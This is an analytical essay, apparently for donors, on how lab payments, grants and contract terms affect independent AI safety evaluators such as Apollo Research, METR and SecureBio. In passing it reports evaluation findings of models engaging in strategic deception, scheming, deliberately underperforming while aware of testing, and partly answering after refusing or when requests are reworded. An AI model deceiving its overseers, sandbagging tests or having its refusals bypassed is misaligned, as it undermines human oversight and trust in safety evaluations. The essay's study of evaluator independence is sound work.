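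Not every renewal should double the odds that a lab is sincere. A lab that receives a flattering report has good reason to renew whether or not it cares about safety. If 90% of sincere labs and 80% of insincere ones would renew after such a report, the renewal multiplies the odds of sincerity by only about 1.1. Ten such renewals may be weaker evidence than one that follows a damaging report. A finding that a model is frighteningly capable is not necessarily damaging, because a lab that buys evaluations as advertising would be delighted to renew after it.

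Free credits rank low as evidence that a lab values the work because they cost the lab less than their list price, especially if it has spare computing capacity. A single gift also ranks low, since the lab can make it and never revisit the decision. A lab that pays full price has at least compared the work with other uses of the money. Full payment is a little weaker as evidence for OpenAI, because it offers to pay all its outside assessors. Which assessors it chooses and which it asks back are better clues.

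Freedom to publish raises the ratio because a lab with something to hide would avoid an evaluator who can reveal it. Contracts and practice can differ, though. METR (2026), in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, described an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for confidentiality and intellectual property. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of that review, but it told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block parts of the report. When a lab has such a right, published criticism is decent evidence that the lab tolerates criticism. A run of mild reports is much weaker evidence that there was nothing to criticise, because outsiders can't see what the lab might have stopped.

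A documented change in the lab's conduct is the most informative item in the table because it usually takes more than one sympathetic person inside the lab. A safety team can commission a report on its own budget, but it usually has to persuade colleagues with other priorities before it can change a test procedure or delay a release.

Two donors can agree on the likelihood ratio and still disagree about the lab. With a ratio of 4, a donor who began 10% confident that the lab cares about safety ends at 31%, and one who began at 70% ends at 90%. Applying the rule won't settle whether a particular lab cares about safety, but it requires each donor to say how an indifferent lab would have behaved, a step that many arguments over lab payments skip.

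### When the lab doesn't pay

By the same rule, a missing payment counts as evidence only if the donor had reason to expect one. Suppose 60% of labs that value an evaluator's work would buy its service, and 30% of labs that don't value the work would too. If a lab doesn't buy, the ratio is 40% ÷ 70%, or 0.57, and the donor's estimate of the chance that the lab values the work falls from 40% to 28%, which counts against the evaluator.

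Now suppose the group campaigns for governments to restrict what labs may build. Perhaps 2% of labs that valued its work would pay for it, and 1% of those that didn't. The ratio for a missing payment is 98% ÷ 99%, so the donor's estimate stays at 40% to the nearest whole number. ControlAI is one such group, and its adviser argues in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* that labs should have to prove that their research won't cause human extinction before they continue it. A lab executive who privately found that argument convincing would still be very unlikely to fund ControlAI.

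There are other reasons why a lab might not pay for work it wants. METR refuses money from labs, so its lack of lab income is no evidence of what they think of it (the likelihood ratio is exactly 1). ControlAI's adviser complains that evaluators use philanthropic and public money to help labs with their testing for free. If so, labs have little reason to pay for tests they already get.

Some safety work has no natural customer. *How profits can drive AI safety*, a Transformer article that favours commercial safety work, concedes that profit-driven work alone is unlikely to solve some of the gravest dangers, such as existential threats from misaligned systems. A donor who ranked groups by lab payments would give low ranks to critics, groups that refuse the money and groups studying problems that nobody has a commercial reason to solve. The ranking would mostly measure how easily each group's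 work fits into a lab's budget.

### Drifting towards what labs buy

Payments can also change the work that a donor is trying to judge. Suppose labs paid a nonprofit $300,000 last year, all for safety tests, and $900,000 this year, including $600,000 for capability tests, which measure how good a model is at useful tasks. Their total payments tripled, but they spent the same amount on safety tests in both years. A lab with no interest in safety would still buy capability tests, so a donor should ask for the split, because the total alone would lead them to greatly overestimate how strongly the payments show that labs value the safety work.

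Hobbhahn calls this process "getting pulled sideways", and he gives examples besides the pull towards capability tests. A group might build software that monitors for unsafe behaviour, discover that customers will pay more to use it to analyse capabilities, and move its staff to that work. Or it might start by selling safety tools to labs, find too few labs to support a business, and end up making something else for ordinary companies. Drift is hard to recognise from inside because the justification for each step, perhaps that the income will pay for more safety work, may be true.

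Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is also hard to judge from outside. ControlAI's adviser described it as a startup that uses this research to improve capabilities. A commenter called that description unfair, but agreed that Goodfire does some capability work and wished it did less. They disagree mainly about how much of Goodfire's work goes toward capabilities, which a list of its clients wouldn't settle.

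Another commenter on Hobbhahn's essay argues well that markets correct bad ideas and that a group which follows its customers is learning. Many successful companies changed direction at least once, so a safety startup may do better to find anything that sells, grow, and return to the harder problem with more money and a bigger team. That could work, but a donor would have to believe that the group will still want to return after it has hired people and taken on investors for the other business. The commenter gives no particular reason to expect that.

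### What demand for Apollo shows

Apollo Research is a useful test case because it publicly cited demand for its work. In January 2026, it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, a charity that had hosted it, to become a public benefit corporation. It said that "quickly growing market demand" for its safety research and evaluations would be hard to serve at scale as a nonprofit. It gave no figures for sales, prices or customer numbers.

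The announcement alone should barely change a donor's view of the work. Almost any group making this change would say that demand was growing, and Apollo had other reasons to make it. In its December 2024 update, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropic funders, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising. According to Hobbhahn's essay, computing may become the organisation's largest expense within a few years, and private investors probably move faster than philanthropists. A group short of donations and facing large bills might turn to investors even if labs were only mildly interested in its work. *Don't default to nonprofit* reports that Apollo and Elicit, another organisation that began as a nonprofit, both said they set up for-profit entities so that they could scale up.

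Apollo Research's record with the labs is better evidence. Its results page lists 16 system cards between August 2024 and July 2026: 12 from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Meta. The page doesn't show who paid for what. But Apollo generally asks to be paid fair market value, and refuses separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it tests, so any money it received from these labs was probably a fee for particular work.

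The Anthropic entries come closest to the fourth row of the table. In May 2025 Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Four months later it found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes deliberately underperformed and was strongly aware that it was being tested. In February 2026 Apollo declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic kept giving access to an evaluator that had published unflattering findings about its models, which a lab that only wanted reassurance would be unlikely to do. No later Anthropic model appears on the list up to July 2026. Anthropic may have lost interest, Apollo may have decided that its tests no longer gave clear answers, or the work may have continued outside the system cards.

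OpenAI's 12 entries are weaker evidence than they look, because Apollo's recent verdicts on OpenAI's models have mostly been mild. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison. A lab has little reason not to renew after a report like that. OpenAI's decision to have Apollo test GPT-4.5 is more informative, because it came two months after Apollo reported, in December 2024, that OpenAI's o1 could scheme. But Leicht thinks findings like the o1 result help OpenAI's marketing, so the ratio for that renewal is lower than for Anthropic's return after the Opus 4 report.

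A likelihood ratio between 2 and 3 seems fair for the evidence as a whole, allowing for the missing payment terms. With that ratio, a donor who was 40% confident that these labs value Apollo's safety work would become 57% to 67% confident. Someone who could confirm that Anthropic paid full price each time could reasonably use a higher ratio.

The demand that Apollo cites also covers more than the labs' demand for evaluations. In an earlier update, Apollo Research reported that the British government's AI institute had contracted it to develop tests for deception, which is evidence of the institute's priorities rather than a lab's. Investors funded Apollo's new company to build out its products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents, and were betting partly on sales to businesses that use such agents. Apollo also chose investors who support its mission, so some of them may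 have accepted worse prospects than an ordinary fund would. Hobbhahn describes the market for these products as closer to one that somebody has to create than to one that is bound to appear, so some of the demand Apollo cites is a forecast.

The evidence is mixed on whether Apollo has drifted toward work that is easy to sell. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that its research agenda had shifted from scheming evaluations to what it calls the science of scheming, which asks whether and how the behaviour will arise in future systems. Labs have a less obvious reason to buy that research than a test of next month's model, so Apollo seems to be moving away from the easiest work to sell. But it still planned to improve its evaluations for its work with frontier labs, and the same update describes Watcher, a product Apollo had built that monitors coding agents in real time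 and lets users see what all their agents are doing.

Watcher resembles Hobbhahn's example of a safety group that turns to ordinary business customers because there are too few labs. He would reply that monitoring is the area where he expects lessons from today's customers to carry over best to more dangerous systems. That may be right, and he admits that almost everything depends on this assumption. Apollo has separated its product team from its research. It has also reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first, and it will reserve a second when the board grows. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The board has three seats, so the other directors can outvote him.

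The record also can't show how much weight a lab gives Apollo's findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that evaluations inside labs "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development. Apollo's own pilot at OpenAI began two months later. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed the project, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. So OpenAI wanted Apollo to work inside the lab, but apparently not enough to give it everything it needed to answer that question.

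Apollo's complaint criticised a current client in public, on a matter that OpenAI can't easily turn into advertising, so donors can learn something from how OpenAI responds. The pilot is due to run for four months, until about March 2027. If OpenAI then invites Apollo back with wider access, that would be stronger evidence that it values the work than another year of system cards. If it quietly chooses someone else, donors should take that seriously too, though OpenAI could have ordinary reasons for doing so.

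## Reading grants from lab-backed funds and foundations

When a lab hires an evaluator, it chooses the group and agrees to a price. When a lab-backed fund makes a grant, the lab may have done neither, because it pays into the fund first and other people choose the grantees. The main example is the AI Safety Fund, which supports research on the risks of frontier models.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page also lists four philanthropic backers: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. It gives only a combined total of more than $10 million, so an outsider can't work out any lab's share.

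The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. So the labs' own industry body now manages grants to people who study the labs' models.

The AI Safety Fund began its first round of grants in 2024 without an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's April announcement, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, said the money would go to "solicited grantees" working on new ways to evaluate frontier models. It didn't name the grantees or give sums, but promised to announce the awards in July. In November 2024 the fund published an update on its grantmaking and opened its first competitive calls.

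That first round probably funded two tests of dangerous biological knowledge, since researchers had finished both by mid-2025, months before the Forum announced any later awards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes both tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, some with original micrographs, check whether a model can help someone troubleshoot a virology experiment. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and in June 2025 was waiting for a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

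For the second round, the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting a year or less. The fund aimed to support eight to ten projects across biosecurity and cybersecurity, and issued further calls on AI agents and synthetic content. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 winners from over 100 proposals. They received more than $5 million between them, or about $455,000 each on average:

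- **Biology:** the California Institute of Technology, Faculty AI, FutureHouse and SecureBio, for work that included detecting engineered proteins and testing whether AI agents can carry out dangerous tasks.
- **Cybersecurity:** Morgan State University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Nemesys Insights, for work that included comparing how people perform with and without AI tools.
- **Agents and safeguards:** Apollo Research, FAR.AI, the University of Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI, for work that included monitoring agents and overseeing groups of them.

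If the fund's total is close to $10 million, less than $5 million was left for the first round, running costs and any future spending. The Forum plans to spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" and doesn't mention another open competition in that plan.

### What a pooled fund shows about one lab

A grant from the fund is very little evidence of what any one lab thinks of the grantee. A lab that committed money in 2023 did so before most of these researchers had proposed anything. Even if the four labs had supplied the whole $10 million in equal parts, making each lab's share of an average second-round grant about $114,000, OpenAI would have decided only to join the fund, not to spend $114,000 on the University of Toronto. Each grant reflects one reviewing decision, so a donor who reads it as an endorsement from four labs counts that decision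 four times.

The fund is also small compared with its members. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.7 million an hour. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the fund's total in 78 minutes and a quarter of it in about 20.

That comparison is unfair to Anthropic as it was in 2023, when it was a far smaller company. Even in the third quarter of 2025, on revenue of $1.4 billion, it would have taken about 16 hours to earn $10 million. But the Forum gave the total as "$10 million+" in April 2024 and still does, so the members don't seem to have added much as they grew. Because they also pay for safety work in other ways, the fund is a fair measure only of how much they will spend on outside research that somebody else chooses.

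A second-round grant does show that reviewers preferred the project to most of the others. Suppose 20 of 100 proposals were excellent, and the reviewers funded six of those and five of the other 80. A funded project would then have about a 55% chance of being excellent, compared with 20% for a proposal picked at random. This is useful evidence, of the same sort a donor would get from any competent foundation. Its value depends on the reviewers, whom the Forum's announcement doesn't name.

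### Four tests of distance

The less say a lab has in a grant decision, the less the grant can compromise the grantee, and the weaker it is as evidence of what the lab wants. A nonprofit can't fairly present the same grant both as proof that OpenAI needs its work and as money over which OpenAI has no say. Four questions help a donor judge how much say the lab had.

**Who sets the topics?** Labs can shape research without rejecting any proposals if the call leaves out subjects they dislike. The biosecurity call invited work on removing hazardous knowledge from models, on making open-weight models resistant to tampering, and on whether models could help someone hide a weapons project. These are real dangers that the labs also want solved. Every project had to concern frontier models or related tools, and in the first round researchers could only study versions that labs had already deployed.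 A study of how labs use unreleased models internally would not have qualified in that round.

**Who picks the grantees?** Meridian said in its call that the fund was independent of its funders and that applicants could be critical of them and still get a grant. That was a good rule, and Meridian was well placed to apply it because, unlike the Forum, it wasn't a trade body for labs. Biosecurity proposals were due in January 2025, the Forum took over from Meridian around the middle of the year, and it announced the winners in December. A donor to one of the 11 winners could reasonably ask who made the final choice.

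**Who decides on renewal?** A grantee that already has its money loses nothing by annoying the funder unless it hopes for more, so a grant's length matters as much as its size. A nonprofit with $1.5 million guaranteed for three years can publish an awkward result in the first year and still pay its staff in the third, while one that gets $500,000 a year must apply again twice in that time. Grants in the second round last at most one year, which puts grantees closer to the position of the second nonprofit, and any further money would come from a fund that the Forum manages.

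**Can members use the results first?** If labs receive a benchmark months before anyone else, the grant starts to look like commissioned research. The fund does fairly well here, since its call favoured open release unless that would be dangerous, and regulators and academics, as well as the labs' safety teams, can get the virology test. The Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio are also paying for a laboratory study of whether novices do better with an AI model than with the internet alone. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts will review the results and decide when to release them. The labs have no formal veto under this arrangement, but it could still delay a finding that embarrasses them.

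Apollo Research has a rule against separate grants from labs whose models it tests, but two of those labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, paid into the fund that now supports its work on monitors for scheming agents. Apollo could argue that the fund isn't a lab and that neither company chose the project, though that argument was stronger while Meridian ran the fund. The grant doesn't clearly break Apollo's rule, but a donor who relies on the rule should ask Apollo how it treats pooled money.

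### Grants that labs award themselves

Some programmes have no intermediary. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper on adapting the economy and public institutions to advanced AI. The following month, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) invited outsiders to apply for money to build on, refine or challenge the paper. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced the 14 winning projects in August, under the heading of its global affairs work. The grants are therefore some evidence of what OpenAI's policy staff wanted, but much weaker evidence of what its safety researchers wanted.

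The 14 winners shared $1 million, an average of about $71,000. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reported that each could also receive up to $1 million in API credits, while Semafor reported up to $1 million in credits for all 14 together. The credits could be worth up to 14 times as much as the cash by the first account, but no more than the cash by the second. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, for example, will use its credits in a project on sharing information about AI-related biological risks across borders. A donor would have to ask whether its grant is mostly cash or mostly free model use.

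Labs can also fund researchers through a government program. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the Alignment Project, which labs help to fund. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute's staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.

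| Programme | Who sets the topics | Who picks the grantees | Applications | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second round | Meridian, within the fund's purpose | Meridian ran the competition at first; the Forum took over before the awards | Over 100 | 11 |
| OpenAI's policy grants | OpenAI, starting from its own paper | OpenAI | Over 400 | 14 |
| Alignment Project, first round | The British government's institute | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | Over 800 | 60 |

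OpenAI's programme was the most selective, with at most 3.5% of applicants succeeding, compared with at most 7.5% for the Alignment Project and 11% for the AI Safety Fund. That doesn't make its grants the best evidence of quality, because a low success rate means only that the judges had many proposals to choose from, and these judges chose what suited OpenAI.

Headline totals can also combine cash with non-cash contributions. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) described a new British laboratory with backing of up to £300 million from the government and companies. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that £100 million of this would come from the government, while OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in credits and model access, but no cash. Two thirds of the headline figure therefore depends on the prices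 the companies set for their own products. If serving the models cost them a quarter of those prices, their contribution would cost them at most £50 million.

Sometimes a lab offers access to a model instead of money. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, a programme from May 2026, lets vetted developers and US government partners use its GPT-Rosalind model for work on biological defence. OpenAI does the vetting. The programme may be valuable to a biosecurity nonprofit, but the nonprofit would depend on OpenAI for a tool it couldn't buy elsewhere.

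### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation operates on a much larger scale than the AI Safety Fund. Taylor, its chair, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba described more than $130 million in grants that the Foundation was finalising under its AI Resilience programme, which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, introduced a separate science programme that began with more than $125 million. Each of these two programme amounts is more than 12 times the AI Safety Fund's stated minimum.

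The Foundation is legally a charity, but it is closely tied to the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out the arrangement that took effect in October 2025:

- The Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time.
- It owned 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and holds a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.
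- All but one of its directors at the time also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

The overlap has changed a little since then. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI, as a director. He will only observe the company's board, but two finance executives the Foundation recruited, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, which Taylor chairs. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the AI Resilience programme, is a co-founder of OpenAI.

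The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* quotes critics who contrast the OpenAI Foundation with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls drug companies but, they say, has a fully independent board. One critic found it hard to see how essentially the same people could both follow a charitable mission and maximise a company's profits.

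The Foundation's stake also ties it to OpenAI financially. If OpenAI's value fell by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion on the 2025 figures. A nonprofit that applies for a grant is asking an organisation whose wealth rises and falls with one lab's reputation. This makes it harder for the Foundation to pass a test of independence than for the AI Safety Fund, even if the Foundation's staff never speak to the company about a grant.

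### SecureBio's $17.2 million

In 2026 the Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's Detection division, which looks for new outbreaks by reading the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. The method doesn't depend on a list of known germs, so it could catch an engineered one. According to SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning*, the division aims to use the money over the next year to cut the time from collecting a sample to a usable result from 14 days to three, start swab collection in three more cities, and pay outsiders to look for ways an attacker could evade the system.

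SecureBio also has an AI division that tests frontier models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. In April 2026 the AI team was evaluating GPT-5.5 before its release while the Foundation was still deciding on the Detection grant. OpenAI paid for that evaluation. The overlap gave SecureBio a reason to please OpenAI while it was judging OpenAI's product.

The AI team's report included unfavorable findings about the model. SecureBio had access to two versions of it from 2 to 9 April, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The model scored higher than every human expert who had taken the virology test that the AI Safety Fund helped pay for. It usually declined dangerous requests, but it sometimes announced a refusal and then gave part of the answer anyway. Testers could also weaken its refusals by rewording a request. SecureBio published these findings while the grant was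 pending, and the head of the Detection division has cited this as the strongest evidence that the money didn't affect the evaluators.

Publishing the refusal problem is decent evidence against crude pressure, but weaker evidence against the bias that most worries the donor, a gradual drift towards generosity that nobody asks for. Suppose an unbiased team would have published the problem 95% of the time, and a team that had become slightly too generous would have published it 75% of the time, in gentler words. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so if the donor began 70% confident that the team was unbiased, he should end at about 75%. The report also called the model's refusals relatively robust, and an outsider can't tell whether a team with no grant at stake would have chosen a harsher phrase.

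The grant has better safeguards than the evaluation fee. SecureBio may spend the grant only on Detection and keeps it in a separate account, and the two divisions have separate leaders and budgets. The grant doesn't restrict what anyone at SecureBio can publish, and Detection staff don't review the AI team's reports. The Foundation also wanted these limits, and asked to see SecureBio's policies before it paid. With the fee, nothing separates the evaluators from the payment, though SecureBio says it charges only enough to recover its costs, never lets a fee depend on results, and discloses funding in every public report.

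For that reason, the head of Detection thinks the fee is the tighter connection. He is right about who feels it, but the amounts suggest that the grant is the tighter one. If the GPT-5.5 evaluation cost $150,000, the grant was about 115 times larger, and SecureBio would only have broken even on the evaluation. One board is ultimately responsible for both divisions, and it has far more to lose from displeasing the Foundation than from OpenAI choosing another evaluator.

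A grant to one division can also help another, even if their budgets are separate. In November 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio's general support, which it could spend on either division. Suppose SecureBio had planned to put $500,000 of that into Detection this year. The Foundation's money could now cover the same work, freeing the $500,000 for the AI team. The evaluators would then benefit from the Foundation's grant without receiving any of its money. A donor can check for this by asking whether the AI division's budget rose after the grant.

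The need for renewal is the bigger weakness, because the Foundation's grant covers only about a year's work. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* records a $3.43 million grant to the same detection programme in February 2025, a fifth the size of the Foundation's. A year from now, SecureBio may have to replace the Foundation's money, shrink the programme or ask the Foundation again. A critic of the grant argued that several years of guaranteed funding would have been a real gesture of independence. The head of Detection replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year, and conceded that this might have been a mistake.

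SecureBio could probably have done without OpenAI's money, though its head of Detection estimates that refusing funds linked to OpenAI would have delayed the work by about six months. Refusing money linked to any lab would have been much harder, because he would then also exclude donations from Anthropic's employees and probably from Coefficient Giving. SecureBio evaluates Anthropic's models too, so replacing the Foundation with donors from Anthropic would have created a conflict of interest with Anthropic instead.

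He also discussed two worries unrelated to biased reports. The first is that labs might relax their own safeguards if better outbreak detection makes them feel safer. He thinks this effect is real but small, because faster detection covers only one route to a biological catastrophe and wouldn't prevent all the harm even there. The second came from the critic, who thought he was trusting too much in the legal and reputational forces meant to restrain OpenAI. He largely agreed that those forces were losing to commercial pressure, but answered that one grant hardly changes the balance. That seems right, since a company already racing ahead can continue without SecureBio's approval.

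His largest concern was that the grant could give OpenAI political cover. The company could point to it as proof that it is dealing with biological risk, even though the Foundation made the grant, and so escape pressure for costlier measures. He noted that museums or rural ambulances would have brought better publicity than defences against engineered germs, which many people still regard as science fiction. That is a good argument that the Foundation wasn't seeking publicity, but it doesn't settle how OpenAI will use the grant. A lab accused of making bioweapons easier to build would find pandemic defence a much more relevant answer than a museum. Donors can watch whether OpenAI's lobbyists and executives cite the grant when they oppose mandatory testing or limits on what models may do in biology.

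## Tracing how a payment can bend an evaluation

SecureBio criticised GPT-5.5 in an evaluation that OpenAI paid for, so a payment doesn't always soften a report. But a donor who reads a finished report sees only the result of a long series of decisions about the evaluator, the question, the deadline, the interpretation of unclear results and the wording. A lab can influence each of these decisions, often without asking for anything, and some of this influence is much harder to detect afterwards than the rest.

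### Choosing the evaluator and the question

An outside evaluation usually begins when a lab opts into one or commissions and pays for one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the lab controls the terms either way. All four writers belong to a foundation for independent evaluation, so they may well want labs to have less control, but their description fits OpenAI's published contract terms.

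A lab that chooses who evaluates its models can bias the published record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five groups could test a new model for a dangerous skill. Because some use stricter methods than others, their chances of raising an alarm about the same borderline model are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. If the group were picked at random, the chance of an alarm would be 70%. If the lab always picked one of the two most lenient groups, the chance would fall to 55% on average. Each group could still truthfully say that the lab never interfered with its work.

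The lab may have good reasons for its choice, because few groups can do this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires expertise in assessing frontier models and rules out evaluators that hold equity in the lab or depend on it financially or operationally. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. Kalkar and colleagues cite research which found that evaluators and lab employees often share social networks and ideas about AI risk. With so few evaluators available, a lab could therefore choose one at random and still get someone whose views are close to those of its own staff.

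A donor can list who tested each of a lab's recent models to look for signs that the lab drops critical evaluators. If a group disappears from the list after a harsh report, it's worth asking both the group and the lab why, since the group may have left for its own reasons.

The lab usually has a large say in what gets evaluated too. OpenAI's plan for its current pilot with METR, which Mowshowitz quotes, limits the first phase to OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. That seems a reasonable place to start, but METR won't learn in this phase whether something went wrong in a smaller run. Apollo Research's project at OpenAI is narrower. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers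 and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. These claims are well worth testing, but an evaluator assigned to check them has less reason to look for other problems.

The best evidence that an evaluation's scope was narrowed is the difference between what the evaluator first proposed and what it did. Evaluators rarely publish their first proposals, so Apollo's public complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its project was unusual.

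### Access and time

A launch date puts pressure on an evaluator even if nobody at the lab mentions it. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. An evaluator who wants two more weeks at that point has to ask the lab to postpone the launch. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of labs demanding very short turnaround times and limiting what evaluators could learn about a model.

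Short deadlines favour the lab because an evaluator that runs out of time usually reports finding no evidence of a problem. Suppose a model has a rare failure that a competent team has a 10% chance of discovering each day. The team has a 52% chance of finding it within a week (1 − 0.9⁷) and a 96% chance within 30 days. A clean result from the one-week test is therefore weak reassurance, because a team would miss the failure almost half the time.

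Many readers won't make that adjustment. They see that an outside group tested the model and found nothing.

Giving evaluators more time doesn't fix everything. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise while a lab uses a model internally, long before outsiders normally see it, and that other risks depend on the lab's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if people accept this argument, but METR has made similar points without charging labs for its work.

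Limits on access and time are easier to trace than most kinds of pressure. A good report gives the dates of access, the version tested and any requests that the lab refused. For example, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's autumn project at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work, and held about fifteen interviews. If a report leaves these details out, a donor can ask for them, since an evaluator can often give its dates without revealing secrets about the model.

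### Judgement calls

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times to count attempts to deceive the user. Ten runs contain obvious deception and another 20 are arguable. A fair reader might count ten of the arguable runs, for a total of 20, or 2%. A slightly generous reader might count eight and report 1.8%. Nobody would call that dishonest. But the evaluator also has to decide which prompts to include, what to do with runs in which the software crashed, and which older model to use for comparison. If six such choices each lower the figure by a tenth, 2% becomes about 1.1%.

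An evaluator can make all six choices in good faith. After a series of American accounting scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed moral seduction theory in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. It holds that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. On this account, compromised auditors typically feel honest as they give a good client the benefit of the doubt on one small matter and then another, rather than weighing a bribe against the risk of prison.

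The structure of auditing encourages this. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out that auditors are supposed to represent other people, but the organisations they audit hire and pay them and can fire them. As its title suggests, the article disputes the profession's view that an auditor with integrity can still be independent enough for others to rely on the audit.

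An auditor may deliberately bias a report to please the client, or may sincerely see the evidence the client's way. The threat of punishment can deter deliberate bias, but it has much less effect on an auditor who believes the report.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate deliberate shading from sincere bias. Their experiments compared people's public statements with their private judgments, and gave them clear incentives to be objective. In an invented example, two people read the same 20 arguable transcripts, one on behalf of the lab and one on behalf of the lab's critics. The lab's reader counts eight as deceptive and the critics' reader counts 12. The experimenter then offers each of them $100 for a private answer close to that of a neutral panel. If the lab's reader had been shading on purpose, the answer should now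 move towards ten to win the money. If it stays at eight, the reader probably believes it.

Moore and colleagues found the second pattern. Being affiliated with an interested party easily swayed people's judgements, and the effect persisted when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their public and private judgements agreed, which indicates that they believed their biased assessments.

An experiment like this can show that the bias exists, but not how large it is among professionals whose colleagues check their work and who have reputations to protect. Statistical studies of auditors' fees give more direct evidence of its size. Still, it would be surprising if AI evaluators were immune. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in a 2002 article that very little ambiguity is enough to produce biased judgements, and that people can't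 control their biases even when they try. AI evaluation probably offers more ambiguity than accounting, because it is much younger and has fewer settled rules. They also warned that disclosing a conflict could make the person who discloses it more biased, and that investors can't accurately correct for it.

Biased judgement calls leave very little trace. A donor could ask an evaluator for a list of the close calls in a report and check how many went the lab's way, but only a strong pattern would stand out. A fair evaluator who was equally likely to decide each of 12 close calls either way would still favour the lab in at least nine of them about 7% of the time. A better check is to have a second team classify the same transcripts without knowing who paid.

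### Fights over publication

After the analysis, the lab usually reads the draft. OpenAI's published contract terms, for example, require its written approval before publication. A lab with this right may never need to use it, because the evaluator can leave out sentences it knows will cause a long argument.

METR has worked with labs under different terms. In its first pilots, on GPT-4 and Claude, it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. By the time of GPT-5, it could publish a report with some parts removed. When a reader asked what had been removed, METR researcher Lucas Sato listed details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the removals had no effect on METR's conclusions.

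In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that, according to two people familiar with the negotiations, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

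The labs' main worry was that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having lab employees watch the visiting teams and banning evaluators from working inside two labs at once. The ban would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on one lab. Another person told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For instance, facts about how a lab trained a model might both help a competitor copy it and explain why it deceives people.

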